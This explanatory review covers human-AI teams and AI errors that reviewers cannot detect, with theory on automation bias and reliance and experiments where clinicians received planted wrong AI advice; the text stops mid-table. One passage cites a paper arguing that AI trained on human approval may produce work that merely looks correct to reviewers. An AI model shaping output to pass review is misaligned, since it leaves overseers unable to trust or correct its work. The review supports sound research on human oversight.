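# Human-AI Teams and Errors That Users Cannot See When They Decide

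## What it means for an AI error to be invisible when someone decides

In human-AI teaming, a person and an AI system work on the same decision, usually with the system advising and the person deciding. Doctors, lawyers, police officers, pilots and civil servants all do some of their work this way. Institutions tend to justify the arrangement by saying that the person will catch the system's errors. That works only for errors the person can recognise before acting, and tasks differ greatly in how many of their errors can be recognised in time.

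How easily a user can catch an AI error before deciding depends on the output. If a language model, a program that generates text, drafts a legal brief and cites a court ruling to support it, the lawyer can look up the ruling in a few minutes. If an image-analysis program reads a chest scan and reports no tumour, the doctor needs a skilled second look at the scan, which the ward may not be able to provide. If a prediction model forecasts that a patient with depression will respond to a particular drug, nobody can check the forecast on the day of the prescription, because the patient's response has not happened yet.

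### Four ways for an error to stay hidden

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to rulings that a language model had invented. These errors were easy to catch, because a search of a legal database before filing would have shown that the rulings did not exist. An unchecked error like this is a wrong output that the user could have recognised by checking, but did not check.

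The program's reading of the scan can be checked, but doing so has a verification cost, which is the time, effort or money someone must spend to find out whether an output is right. A radiologist with a quiet half-hour and the patient's earlier scans may well spot a tumour that the program missed. A junior doctor alone in an emergency department at night may not, and may be unable to wait until morning for someone who would. Explaining the output does not necessarily make it practical to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on why explanations so rarely improve decisions made with AI advice, points out that an explanation can accurately reflect how the system works and still be impractical to verify.

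Skill and money do not help a doctor check the drug forecast. Even with the complete medical record and a week to study it, the doctor cannot tell whether this patient will respond. The doctor can learn this only from outcome feedback, which is later information about what happened.

Sometimes even the outcome does not show whether the model was wrong. If the model forecasts that the drug will fail and the doctor therefore prescribes a different one, nobody sees what the first drug would have done. If the forecast is favourable and the patient takes the drug and recovers, the forecast may still have been wrong, because some people recover from depression without treatment. A randomised trial could estimate how often such forecasts are wrong across many patients, but it could not identify which patients received the wrong ones. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar difficulty when people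 ask language models about life choices, creative work and ethical questions, where there is no agreed right answer to check the advice against.

An undetectable error is a wrong output that the user cannot recognise as wrong with the information, time and skill available when deciding. The tumour missed on the night shift and the failed drug forecast are both undetectable errors, whether or not the truth comes out later. The invented citation is normally detectable, but not by a lawyer with five minutes until the deadline and no access to a database. Whether an error is detectable therefore depends on the user, the task and the time allowed as well as on the output.

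*AI Mismatches* (2025) is a method for finding likely harms in AI product ideas before anyone builds them. It treats how easy errors are to detect as its own axis, separate from how often users expect errors and how much work they take to fix. Spelling mistakes in a word processor are at the easy end because spotting them takes no specialised knowledge, though this assumes the reader knows the language.

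Time matters in another way when software acts as well as advises. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies the failures people encounter when using AI agents, which are systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own. It distinguishes failing to notice an error from noticing it too late to prevent the consequence. If an agent has already sent a payment, the user may easily see that the amount was wrong but be too late to stop it. An agent can also carry a wrong intermediate result into its later steps without the user ever seeing it.

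### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Much of the vocabulary for these failures is older than current AI. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's voluntary choice to switch the automation on or off.

Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines, gives the example of the Royal Majesty, a cruise ship whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

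Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which are more likely when designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. For example, if a fault occurs in one case out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in one per cent of healthy cases, operators will hear about ten false alarms for each true one, and many will stop listening.

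Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people who still work with it. An example would be a hospital that bought a program to read scans, halved the time its radiologists had for each scan, and still relied on them to catch the program's errors. The cut in time would also make some checkable errors undetectable.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, illustrate it with the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement because it relied on a faulty accounting system that was not AI. People inside the organisation had substantial evidence that the software was at fault, but found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters had stolen money.

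Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. An omission error is a failure to act because the system raised no alert. Kahn and colleagues classify the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, as an omission error. The driver-assistance software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, did not intervene. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a series of laboratory studies in which students flew a simulated aircraft with a monitoring aid that occasionally gave wrong instructions. These instructions contradicted the gauges and map on the same screen, which the students knew were always accurate.

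That last detail limits how far the classic studies apply to the drug forecast. Skitka's participants followed about four of the six wrong directives on average, though they could have caught each one by looking at another part of the screen. Training, better displays or more time might reduce unchecked errors like these, but telling people to look harder doesn't help when the screen has no second gauge. Omission errors are hard to catch for a different reason. When the system stays silent, the user has no particular output to check and must watch everything the system was supposed to be watching.

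A user's misinterpretation of an AI output is easy to overlook because the output itself may be correct. For example, a hospital score might estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate within a day. A nurse who reads it as a measure of how ill the patient is now may send help to the wrong patient, and an audit of the score's accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

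Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Whether trust leads to reliance depends on the person's intentions and circumstances. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that someone may also have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. The doctor on the night shift could easily be in that position. A questionnaire about trust is therefore poor evidence of whether people act on wrong outputs.

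Trust can also be well judged and give no help with the case at hand. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. A doctor who knows that a drug-response model is right seven times in ten, and trusts it to just that degree, has nothing to correct. She still does not know whether today's forecast is one of the seven. (Statisticians use calibration for a property of the system: among outputs to which it attaches 70 per cent confidence, 70 per cent should be right. That leaves her in the same position.)

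Over-reliance is acting on an AI output that is wrong, as when a programmer accepts generated code with a security hole. A false override is rejecting an output that was right. Appropriate reliance is accepting the AI's output when it is right and using one's own judgement when it is wrong, as when the programmer keeps the sound functions and rewrites the insecure one.

Measuring this is harder than defining it. The older method that Raees and Papangelis describe compares the advice with the final decision and counts a wrong decision after wrong advice as over-reliance. But the person might have reached the same wrong answer without the advice. Since 2023, studies have often recorded a first decision before showing the advice, then looked only at cases where the two disagreed. They measure how often people who were right at first kept their answer despite wrong advice, and how often people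 who were wrong at first switched to correct advice.

Neither method records whether the person could have told good advice from bad. The lawyer who skips a two-minute search and the doctor who follows a mistaken drug forecast receive the same score. But the doctor cannot rely on the model appropriately in the strict sense, because that requires telling good advice from bad, which is by definition impossible when the error is undetectable. She can only choose a policy, such as following the model for the kinds of patient on whom its record is good. If the model is right more often than she is, always following it may be her best policy. Each of its errors would still count as over-reliance, so a count of over-reliance can include people who were not careless.

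### From cockpits to language models

Early research dealt with aircraft, ships and process plants, where operators often had separate instruments showing the same physical state. Later work on clinical decision support, software that suggests diagnoses or treatments, covered settings where finding the right answer may require a biopsy or take months. The subject now also includes language models. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that these models' outputs can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and that the models present invented content in the same fluent, confident prose as everything else.

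Experience in reviewing people's work may not carry over to reviewing AI work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on handing AI safety research to AI systems, argues that these systems are likely to make errors unlike human ones, which reviewers may struggle to identify. It also argues that training on human approval pushes the work towards looking correct to human judges. This is more a prediction than a measured result, and the paper grants that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

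As researchers began to describe people and AI systems as teams, the measure of success changed from whether the system's output is right to whether the joint decision is right. Researchers commonly look for complementary performance, meaning that the person and system together do better than either would alone. This requires that the two make different mistakes and that someone can tell whose answer to take in a given case. Designers must also decide how to divide the work, including who looks at the case first, who can overrule whom, and which outputs go through without review.

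The word "team" somewhat overstates how much the software resembles a human colleague. A colleague can usually say when a case is beyond them and can answer for a mistake afterwards, but a program isn't guaranteed to do either. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed assume that the human keeps the final decision, which is harder to maintain when agents act over many steps.

### How hidden errors distort the evidence

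An error that nobody notices is not recorded as an error, and this weakens different kinds of evidence in different ways. A theoretical model of review, for example, needs a probability that a reviewer will recognise a wrong output. For errors that went unnoticed, modellers seldom have measurements to base that probability on and must assume it, so their conclusions are only as reliable as that assumption.

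Experiments can measure the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer recognises as wrong, because the experimenters plant the errors themselves. They usually plant many errors. In Skitka's first study, the aid failed or misled on 12 events out of 100. People who meet an error every few minutes probably watch a system differently from people who meet one a month. Experimenters can also plant only errors that they know to be wrong, so their studies leave out the cases where nobody can know. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, who may be unable to see errors that would be obvious to a professional.

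Testing an automatic error detector requires an answer key, which people generally write. If they overlook an error, the key lists a wrong output as correct, and the test counts it as a mistake when the detector correctly flags that output.

Field data often don't include the correct answers. A hospital's log may show that doctors accepted 95 per cent of a program's readings, but not which of those readings were wrong. Hospitals also follow up selectively. Doctors biopsy patients with suspicious scans and send those with clear scans home, so they discover false alarms within weeks but missed tumours much later, if at all.

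Case reports contain only the errors that someone discovered. Invented citations are easily caught because judges and opposing lawyers look rulings up. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to sort 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found that the yearly number involving over-reliance rose between 2015 and 2025. These counts reflect what people report. They cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how many decisions produced the reports, and they will never include a drug forecast that failed without anyone finding out.

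Engineers can avoid part of the problem by assuming that some errors will pass unnoticed and limiting the damage, for instance with a guard, a separate and simpler component that blocks the AI's unsafe outputs. They still have to estimate how often errors get through, and that estimate has to come from the evidence just described. They also have to estimate how often two safeguards fail on the same case for the same reason, which is called a common-mode failure. When the program and the radiologist miss the same faint tumour, the record shows two readings in agreement, so an engineer who takes the failure rate from such records will underestimate it.

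## Theory of why such errors pass human review

Reviewers seldom know for certain that an AI output is wrong, so they have to decide how suspicious it must look before they override it. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a faint signal from noise, describes this kind of decision. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers have already used the theory to study how people detect AI errors.

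### Rare errors and the threshold for overriding

Wrong outputs look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but some wrong outputs look fine and some correct ones look odd. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer's impressions separate wrong outputs from correct ones, and it depends on her skill, information and time. The decision threshold is the level of suspicion at which she overrides an output. If she lowers it, she catches more errors but also overrides more correct outputs. Only better sensitivity lets her catch more errors while overriding fewer correct outputs. An undetectable error looks just like a correct output, so her sensitivity to it is zero, and she can catch such errors only by rejecting correct outputs at the same rate.

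Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 2 per cent are wrong. She catches 40 per cent of the wrong outputs and overrides 5 per cent of the right ones. She therefore catches 8 of the 20 errors and misses 12. She also overrides 49 of the 980 right outputs, so only 8 of her 57 overrides, or 14 per cent, are justified. If the error rate falls to 0.5 per cent and her judgement is unchanged, she catches 2 of the 5 errors and overrides about 50 right outputs, so only about 4 per cent of her overrides are justified.

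The sensible response is to object less often. To keep total costs as low as possible, she should override only when what she sees is more likely to come from a wrong output than from a right one by at least this factor:

(1 − p) / p × (cost of a false override / cost of a missed error)

Here p is the share of outputs that are wrong. The first fraction is 49 at an error rate of 2 per cent and 199 at 0.5 per cent, so she should demand about four times as much evidence at the lower rate.

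The effect on detection can be large. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for wrong and right outputs, her rates of 40 and 5 per cent put the centres of the two curves about 1.4 standard deviations apart. This distance is her sensitivity. Her threshold is then ideal if a missed error is about 13 times as bad as a false override. The table keeps her sensitivity and that ratio fixed and changes only the error rate.

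| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors she catches | Right outputs she overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 56% |
| 2% | 40% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 0.4% |

These figures are for an ideal reviewer who knows the error rate, and real people probably adjust to it less precisely. Still, they suggest that planting many errors in an experiment can greatly inflate the detection rate. A reviewer with the same skill in both settings could catch nearly every error in the laboratory but only a tenth of them at work.

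### How much people rely and how well they decide

In a yes-or-no decision, a false override always turns a right output into a wrong decision. The AI system in the example gets 980 of its 1,000 outputs right. The reviewer leaves 931 of those unchanged and corrects 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so 939 decisions are right. Her review lowers accuracy from 98 to 93.9 per cent, even though she spots errors far better than chance.

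Schoeffer and colleagues explain results like this by separating the quantity of reliance from its quality. The quantity, which they call adherence, is the share of AI recommendations the person follows, and the quality is how well she chooses which ones to follow. Final accuracy depends on both, because it is the share of cases in which she follows a correct recommendation plus the share in which she overrides a wrong one.

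In their main example, the AI is right in 7 cases out of 10 and the person follows 7 of its 10 recommendations. Her final accuracy depends on which ones she follows. It is 100 per cent if she follows exactly the seven right ones, but 40 per cent if all three of her overrides fall on right recommendations. A study that reports only how often people followed the advice therefore cannot show whether they relied on it well.

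A reviewer can override the AI only so often and still improve on it, and this limit falls as the AI becomes more accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues show that adherence, the share of the AI's outputs that the reviewer follows, must exceed twice the AI's accuracy minus 100 per cent. If the system is right 98 per cent of the time, she must follow more than 96 per cent of its outputs. The reviewer in the example follows 94.3 per cent. She makes 57 overrides when there are only 20 errors to find, so at least 37 overrides must be mistaken however well she chooses.

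The distinction matters when researchers test ways of helping people decide. In another hypothetical case from the same paper, people begin by following a random half of the recommendations from a system that is 70 per cent accurate, and get half their decisions right. One kind of explanation cuts adherence to 30 per cent and another raises it to 90 per cent, yet both bring accuracy to 60 per cent. People given the first kind follow only correct recommendations. Those given the second override only correct recommendations, so their accuracy rises only because they defer more.

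The framework deals mainly with yes-or-no decisions, but a doctor who rejects one of ten possible diagnoses still has to find the right one. Accuracy also counts all wrong decisions equally. If a missed error does more than about six times as much harm as a false override, the reviewer's 8 catches outweigh her 49 false overrides, and her work reduces the total harm from errors even though it lowers accuracy.

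### When checking pays

A reviewer can often do more than go by her first impression. She can look up the ruling, repeat the calculation or ask a colleague. A simple rule for when this is worth doing is that checking pays if

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance, as she believes it, that the output is wrong, q is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss if the error goes through, and c is the verification cost.

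If an output has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, an error would lose £1,000 and a check costs £10, the check is worth doing only if it reveals more than 50 per cent of errors. A check that reveals 40 per cent saves £8 on average, which is less than it costs, while one that reveals 90 per cent saves £18. On this rule, an explanation of the output helps only if it makes the check more likely to reveal an error or reduces the check's cost.

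When q is near zero, almost no check is worth its cost. If q is 1 per cent, the loss would have to exceed £50,000 to justify a £10 check. For the drug forecast q is zero, so accepting it may be the doctor's rational choice even if the possible loss is very large. Schoeffer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for yes-or-no decisions. If someone cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones and the AI does better than chance, every override lowers her expected accuracy. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time and she overrides 30 per cent of its recommendations at random, her expected accuracy is 58 per cent.

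This argument assumes that the doctor has no better option, such as a treatment that does little harm if the forecast is wrong. Even where accepting is rational, it is not a safeguard. If q is near zero, the hospital cannot tell from her signature on the form whether the output was right.

The rule also assumes that a check never leads her to reject a right output. Suppose the check with a q of 90 per cent also makes her reject 5 per cent of right outputs, at a loss of £200 each time. That lowers the check's average value from £18 to £8.20, which is less than the £10 it costs.

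A larger omission is that the reviewer spends the time checking, but the loss from an error often falls on a patient, a client or a defendant. If she bears only a tenth of the loss, the better check is worth £1.80 to her, and she will skip it even though it is worth £18 to everyone together. Holding her accountable shifts some of the loss onto her and so encourages checking, but it can also have the opposite effect. If a hospital requires a written justification for overriding the program but not for accepting its answer, following the program is safer for her even when she suspects that it is wrong. Some duties don't depend on this calculation, such as a lawyer's duty to verify citations whether or not a particular search is likely to be worth the time.

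Her belief about p may be the weakest part. If she notices 40 per cent of errors and estimates p from those alone, she will put it at 0.8 per cent. The better check then seems worth £7.20, so she stops doing it and notices even fewer errors, which lowers her estimate again. Short experience also misleads her, because at those rates she has about a two-in-three chance of noticing no errors in her first 50 outputs.

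An accurate average error rate can still mislead. A system that errs 2 per cent of the time overall might err 20 per cent of the time on patients with an unusual condition, and for them even the weaker check would save £80. A reviewer can act on this only if she knows which patients have the condition.

### Attention and the ironies of automation

Under the checking rule, people decide separately whether to check each output, but in practice they often start watching a system less without deciding to. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on this decline in monitoring, called complacency, and on automation bias. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Parasuraman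 and Manzey argue that automation bias also depends partly on attention. A person who already has a suggested answer may give less attention to the evidence against it.

This account makes complacency look less like laziness, since someone who checks a reliable system only occasionally may be dividing her time sensibly and still miss its one failure. It also explains why warnings to be careful may do little. They lower a reviewer's threshold for flagging an error, but she still lacks the evidence she didn't take in. Complacency and automation bias may need different remedies. To try to separate them, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared how people respond the first time a previously reliable aid gives wrong advice and the first time it gives none.

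People who supervise a machine for years face problems beyond staying attentive. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating industrial process control can add to the problems with human operators that it was supposed to remove. Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator to do the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate and to monitor the rest.

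People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites laboratory work showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

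Even an attentive operator would have trouble catching these errors. The plant installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, so the operator can't check them as they happen. He can only judge whether they seem acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for the task in the first place, he has no sound basis for judging that either. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task, and her account is an early description of undetectable error. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until it can no longer do so. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

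Taking over is also hard, because manual skills and knowledge of how the plant behaves fade without use. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone responding to an emergency has no time for this. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the task requires more skill than average from someone whose skills have faded. Operators who had once run the plant by hand could draw on that experience for a while, but their successors would not have it.

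Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Simulators can teach general strategies but cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that remedies such as training, procedures and design can themselves make a problem worse.

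Not all of this applies to reviewing AI outputs. The half-hour limit comes from watching displays on which little happens, so it fits a person supervising an AI agent through a long task better than a doctor reading one report after another. The loss of skill is a more general worry, since a doctor who always starts from the program's reading gets less practice at making her own.

Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, generalized the argument about taking over as the automation conundrum. As automation becomes more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it are less aware of what is going on and what is likely to happen next (situation awareness), and are less likely to be able to take over when needed. In slides titled *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley attributes this loss to poor monitoring, changes in the feedback people get from the system, and the difference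 between doing a task and passively watching it. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page brief from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, extends the argument to AI. It adds that AI systems can bias their users' attention and decisions, and recommends testing the person and the system together.

Despite the conundrum, better automation can still improve safety overall. Suppose a system fails once in 100 trips and the operator recovers from 90 per cent of failures, leaving one accident per 1,000 trips. If a better system fails once in 1,000 trips and the operator, now out of practice, recovers from only 40 per cent of failures, there are 0.6 accidents per 1,000 trips. A designer who assumed that the operator still recovers from 90 per cent would wrongly expect only 0.1 accidents per 1,000 trips.

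Researchers also disagree about how well theories of this type describe real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to another researcher's critique, agree that models which sort automation into types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want the field to move away from constrained, artificial situations. They object to those models rather than to the conundrum itself, but their objection is a reason to be cautious about any prediction based mainly on simplified laboratory tasks.

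### Why two error rates cannot be multiplied

Multiplying two error rates shows how often errors get past a reviewer only if the two sets of errors occur independently. Suppose a program misses 10 per cent of tumours and a radiologist also misses 10 per cent. Together they miss 1 per cent, or 10 in every 1,000, only if the radiologist is as likely to find a tumour that the program missed as any other tumour.

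Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 tumours are faint. The program and the radiologist each miss 55 per cent of the faint tumours and 5 per cent of the rest, which is still 10 per cent overall. About 30 of the faint tumours (100 × 0.55 × 0.55) and 2 of the others (900 × 0.05 × 0.05) now get past both of them. That total of about 32 is more than three times the first estimate because the faint tumours are hard for both to detect, even though neither has influenced the other.

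The radiologist may miss more tumours if she sees the program's answer first. In this example, she misses about a third of the tumours that the program missed. If a reassuring report from the program raises that to 60 per cent, she and the program both miss 60 tumours in 1,000.

The chance that an AI error passes review is the chance that the AI is wrong multiplied by the chance that the reviewer misses an error the AI has made. The second number is one minus the detection rate, and the radiologist's error rate when working alone can't replace it. Engineers who combine safeguards face the same problem when the safeguards fail together, which they call common-mode failure. Dependence can also help, since a person and a program that fail on different kinds of case will miss fewer together than the product of their separate error rates suggests. Nobody can tell from those two rates alone whether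 dependence is helping or hurting.

### The competence shadow

Before a machine goes into use, safety engineers list the ways it could hurt someone. A missing hazard is hard to notice because everything on the list may be correct. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models what happens when an AI system drafts such a list and an engineer reviews it. The paper's running example is a robot that helps elderly people at home. An AI trained on general robotics literature might cover collisions and mechanical faults but leave out how a user with dementia would interact with the robot. The engineer has no complete list to compare the draft with, and experienced engineers working separately would produce different lists.

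The competence shadow is the way an AI's draft narrows an engineer's own thinking. Siddique gives four causes. The draft frames how the engineer thinks about hazards. Checking it leaves her less time to look for hazards it omits. She doubts hazards she thought of herself if the AI did not list them. Finally, managers shorten the schedule when they see a draft appear in minutes.

Siddique assumes that each cause leaves the engineer with only a fraction of her ability to find hazards that the AI missed. The product of these fractions is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. An engineer who would find 85 per cent of all hazards by herself then finds only about 9 per cent of those missing from the draft. If the AI found 65 per cent of all hazards, the finished list contains 68 per cent (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09), which is less than the 85 per cent she would have found without the draft.

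The paper compares this arrangement with three others.

| Who does what | Hazards found, according to Siddique |
|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% |
| AI drafts, engineer reviews | 68% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Engineers do the analysis, AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Engineer makes a full list first, then asks the AI for gaps | 90% |

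Siddique says plainly that the fractions are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The direction of the main result does not need such extreme values. By the paper's own equation, an AI that finds 65 per cent of hazards makes the final list worse whenever the engineer keeps less than about two thirds of her normal ability to find the others. That could well happen, though an engineer who kept three quarters of it would gain from the draft. (The paper also says that the AI would need to find at least 74 per cent of hazards for the draft not to do harm under the illustrative fractions. Its formula gives about 84 per cent.)

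The size of the loss is much less certain. Most of it comes from the 0.3, which is based on the assumption that an engineer with 30 per cent of her effort left for independent searching finds 30 per cent as many hazards as she would with all of it. She would probably find more, because people tend to find the obvious hazards first. In the model, reviewers also keep every real hazard the AI found, and only missed hazards count as losses, so false alarms and wrong severity ratings do not affect the result.

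The comparison between arrangements also has problems. The 88 per cent is for three engineers, while the baseline is for one. With a single engineer, the same equation gives about 84 per cent, slightly less than she finds alone. That cannot be right, because combining two lists never removes a hazard from either. The equation adds blind spots shared by people and AI to the hazards the engineer was already missing. With three engineers, those shared blind spots account for nearly all the hazards still missed, so hiring a fourth would hardly help.

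The advantage of having the engineer go first depends on how much time she has. Siddique's figure of 68 per cent for reviewing a draft assumes a 40 per cent cut in her time, while the 90 per cent for making her own list first assumes no cut. If managers made the same cut in both cases, the model would give about 67 per cent for the engineer who goes first, and her advantage would disappear. Going first keeps the draft from steering her, but managers could still cut the time she needs to make her own list.

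## Experiments in which professionals receive wrong AI advice

Most experiments with planted errors follow the design of *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which came out of the flight-simulator research mentioned earlier. Some students did a task with a fallible monitoring aid and others did the same task without it. The students without the aid did better.

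The group of students who worked without the aid is essential because it shows how many of the mistakes people would have made anyway. Several later experiments have no such group.

### Wrong suggestions in medical cases

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81 and 25 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82 and 46 per cent for very experienced ones.

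Experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images with a wrong suggestion wrong. All the readers could see the images, so a reader with enough skill could have caught these errors. It is less clear how many the inexperienced readers could have caught, because nobody rated the images without a suggestion. Their accuracy on images with correct suggestions doesn't show their skill either, because a reader could get those right by copying the suggestion.

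*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using large language models and evaluating their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six.

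Three physicians who did not know which advice each participant had received then scored the answers. The average score was 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 73.3 per cent with the planted errors, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Both groups received sound advice on three of the six cases. If they did equally well on those, as is likely, the gap on the three cases with planted errors was about 28 points. Only about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises new medical research.

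What the trial cannot show is whether flawed advice is worse than no advice, since every physician had access to the model. (Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, went on to test a remedy.)

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, compared judgements made with and without AI help. According to their own account of the study, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. In some conditions they saw a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, notes that an AI had added to the patient's vital signs,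 or both.

Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. Performance was measured by how well people separated emergencies from other patients, so it could fall by more than 100 per cent. For example, if unaided nurses give emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and other patients a 4, the gap is 3 points. A fall of 100 per cent means that they no longer distinguish the two groups, and a fall of 120 per cent means that they are more concerned about the patients who are not emergencies.

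These are the extremes, and nearly all the participants were students. Still, the result shows why testing the person and the program separately can mislead. The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily when they worked alone, so the two seemed to complement each other. But when the nurses saw a misleading prediction, they got those cases wrong too. They did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and the predictions changed how they assessed the patient. In their article for AI Frontiers, the researchers argue that the nurses had not become lazy or handed over the decision.

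*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a preprint on a randomised trial in one emergency department. A language model drafted discharge documents for children, and doctors edited the drafts, which contained the model's own errors, before signing them. The doctors changed 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly.

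The doctors could probably have caught both kinds of error. A doctor who has just seen a child will know that the vomiting described in the draft never happened, and will usually also know what a colleague's shorthand stands for. An invented symptom contradicts what she saw, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation can fit its sentence so well that she doesn't notice it. Most of the missed expansions therefore look like errors that doctors could have detected but didn't check for. A hospital that counted only edits would see that doctors had changed 83 per cent of the drafts and might conclude that the review was working well.

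These rates are rough because each is based on only 22 errors. Doctors could plausibly catch anywhere from about 11 to 50 per cent of wrong expansions, though even 50 per cent is well below the 82 per cent of unsupported statements they caught. None of the 117 final records in the trial, with or without AI, contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential.

### Learning from what happens to patients

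Wrong advice might do less damage if professionals could see its results and adjust. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave physicians an unusually good chance to do so by showing them every patient's outcome immediately.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians imagined that they were treating a rare disease with a drug still in development. The researchers invented the disease and the drug so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The physicians saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time in random order. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and found out whether the patient had recovered.

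Patients had a 70 per cent chance of recovering with the drug and a 20 per cent chance without it, whatever their label. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both groups, the difference between the two chances of recovery.

The physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients whom the AI had labelled highly sensitive and to 56 per cent of those it had marked as poor candidates. On average, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group, which was too high, and at 51 for the second, which was almost exactly right.

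In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, patients had a 70 per cent chance of recovering with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians still gave the drug to 78 per cent of the supposedly sensitive patients and 37 per cent of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in the researchers' earlier experiments.

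Part of the explanation is that acting on a label changes the evidence a person sees afterwards. The table shows what an average physician would have seen, based on how often participants treated each group and the chances of recovery the researchers set.

| | Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | Experiment 1, "less sensitive" | Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | Experiment 2, "less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
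| Treated patients | 27 | 17 | 23 | 11 |
| Treated and recovered | 19 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| Untreated patients | 3 | 13 | 7 | 19 |
| Untreated and recovered | 1 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
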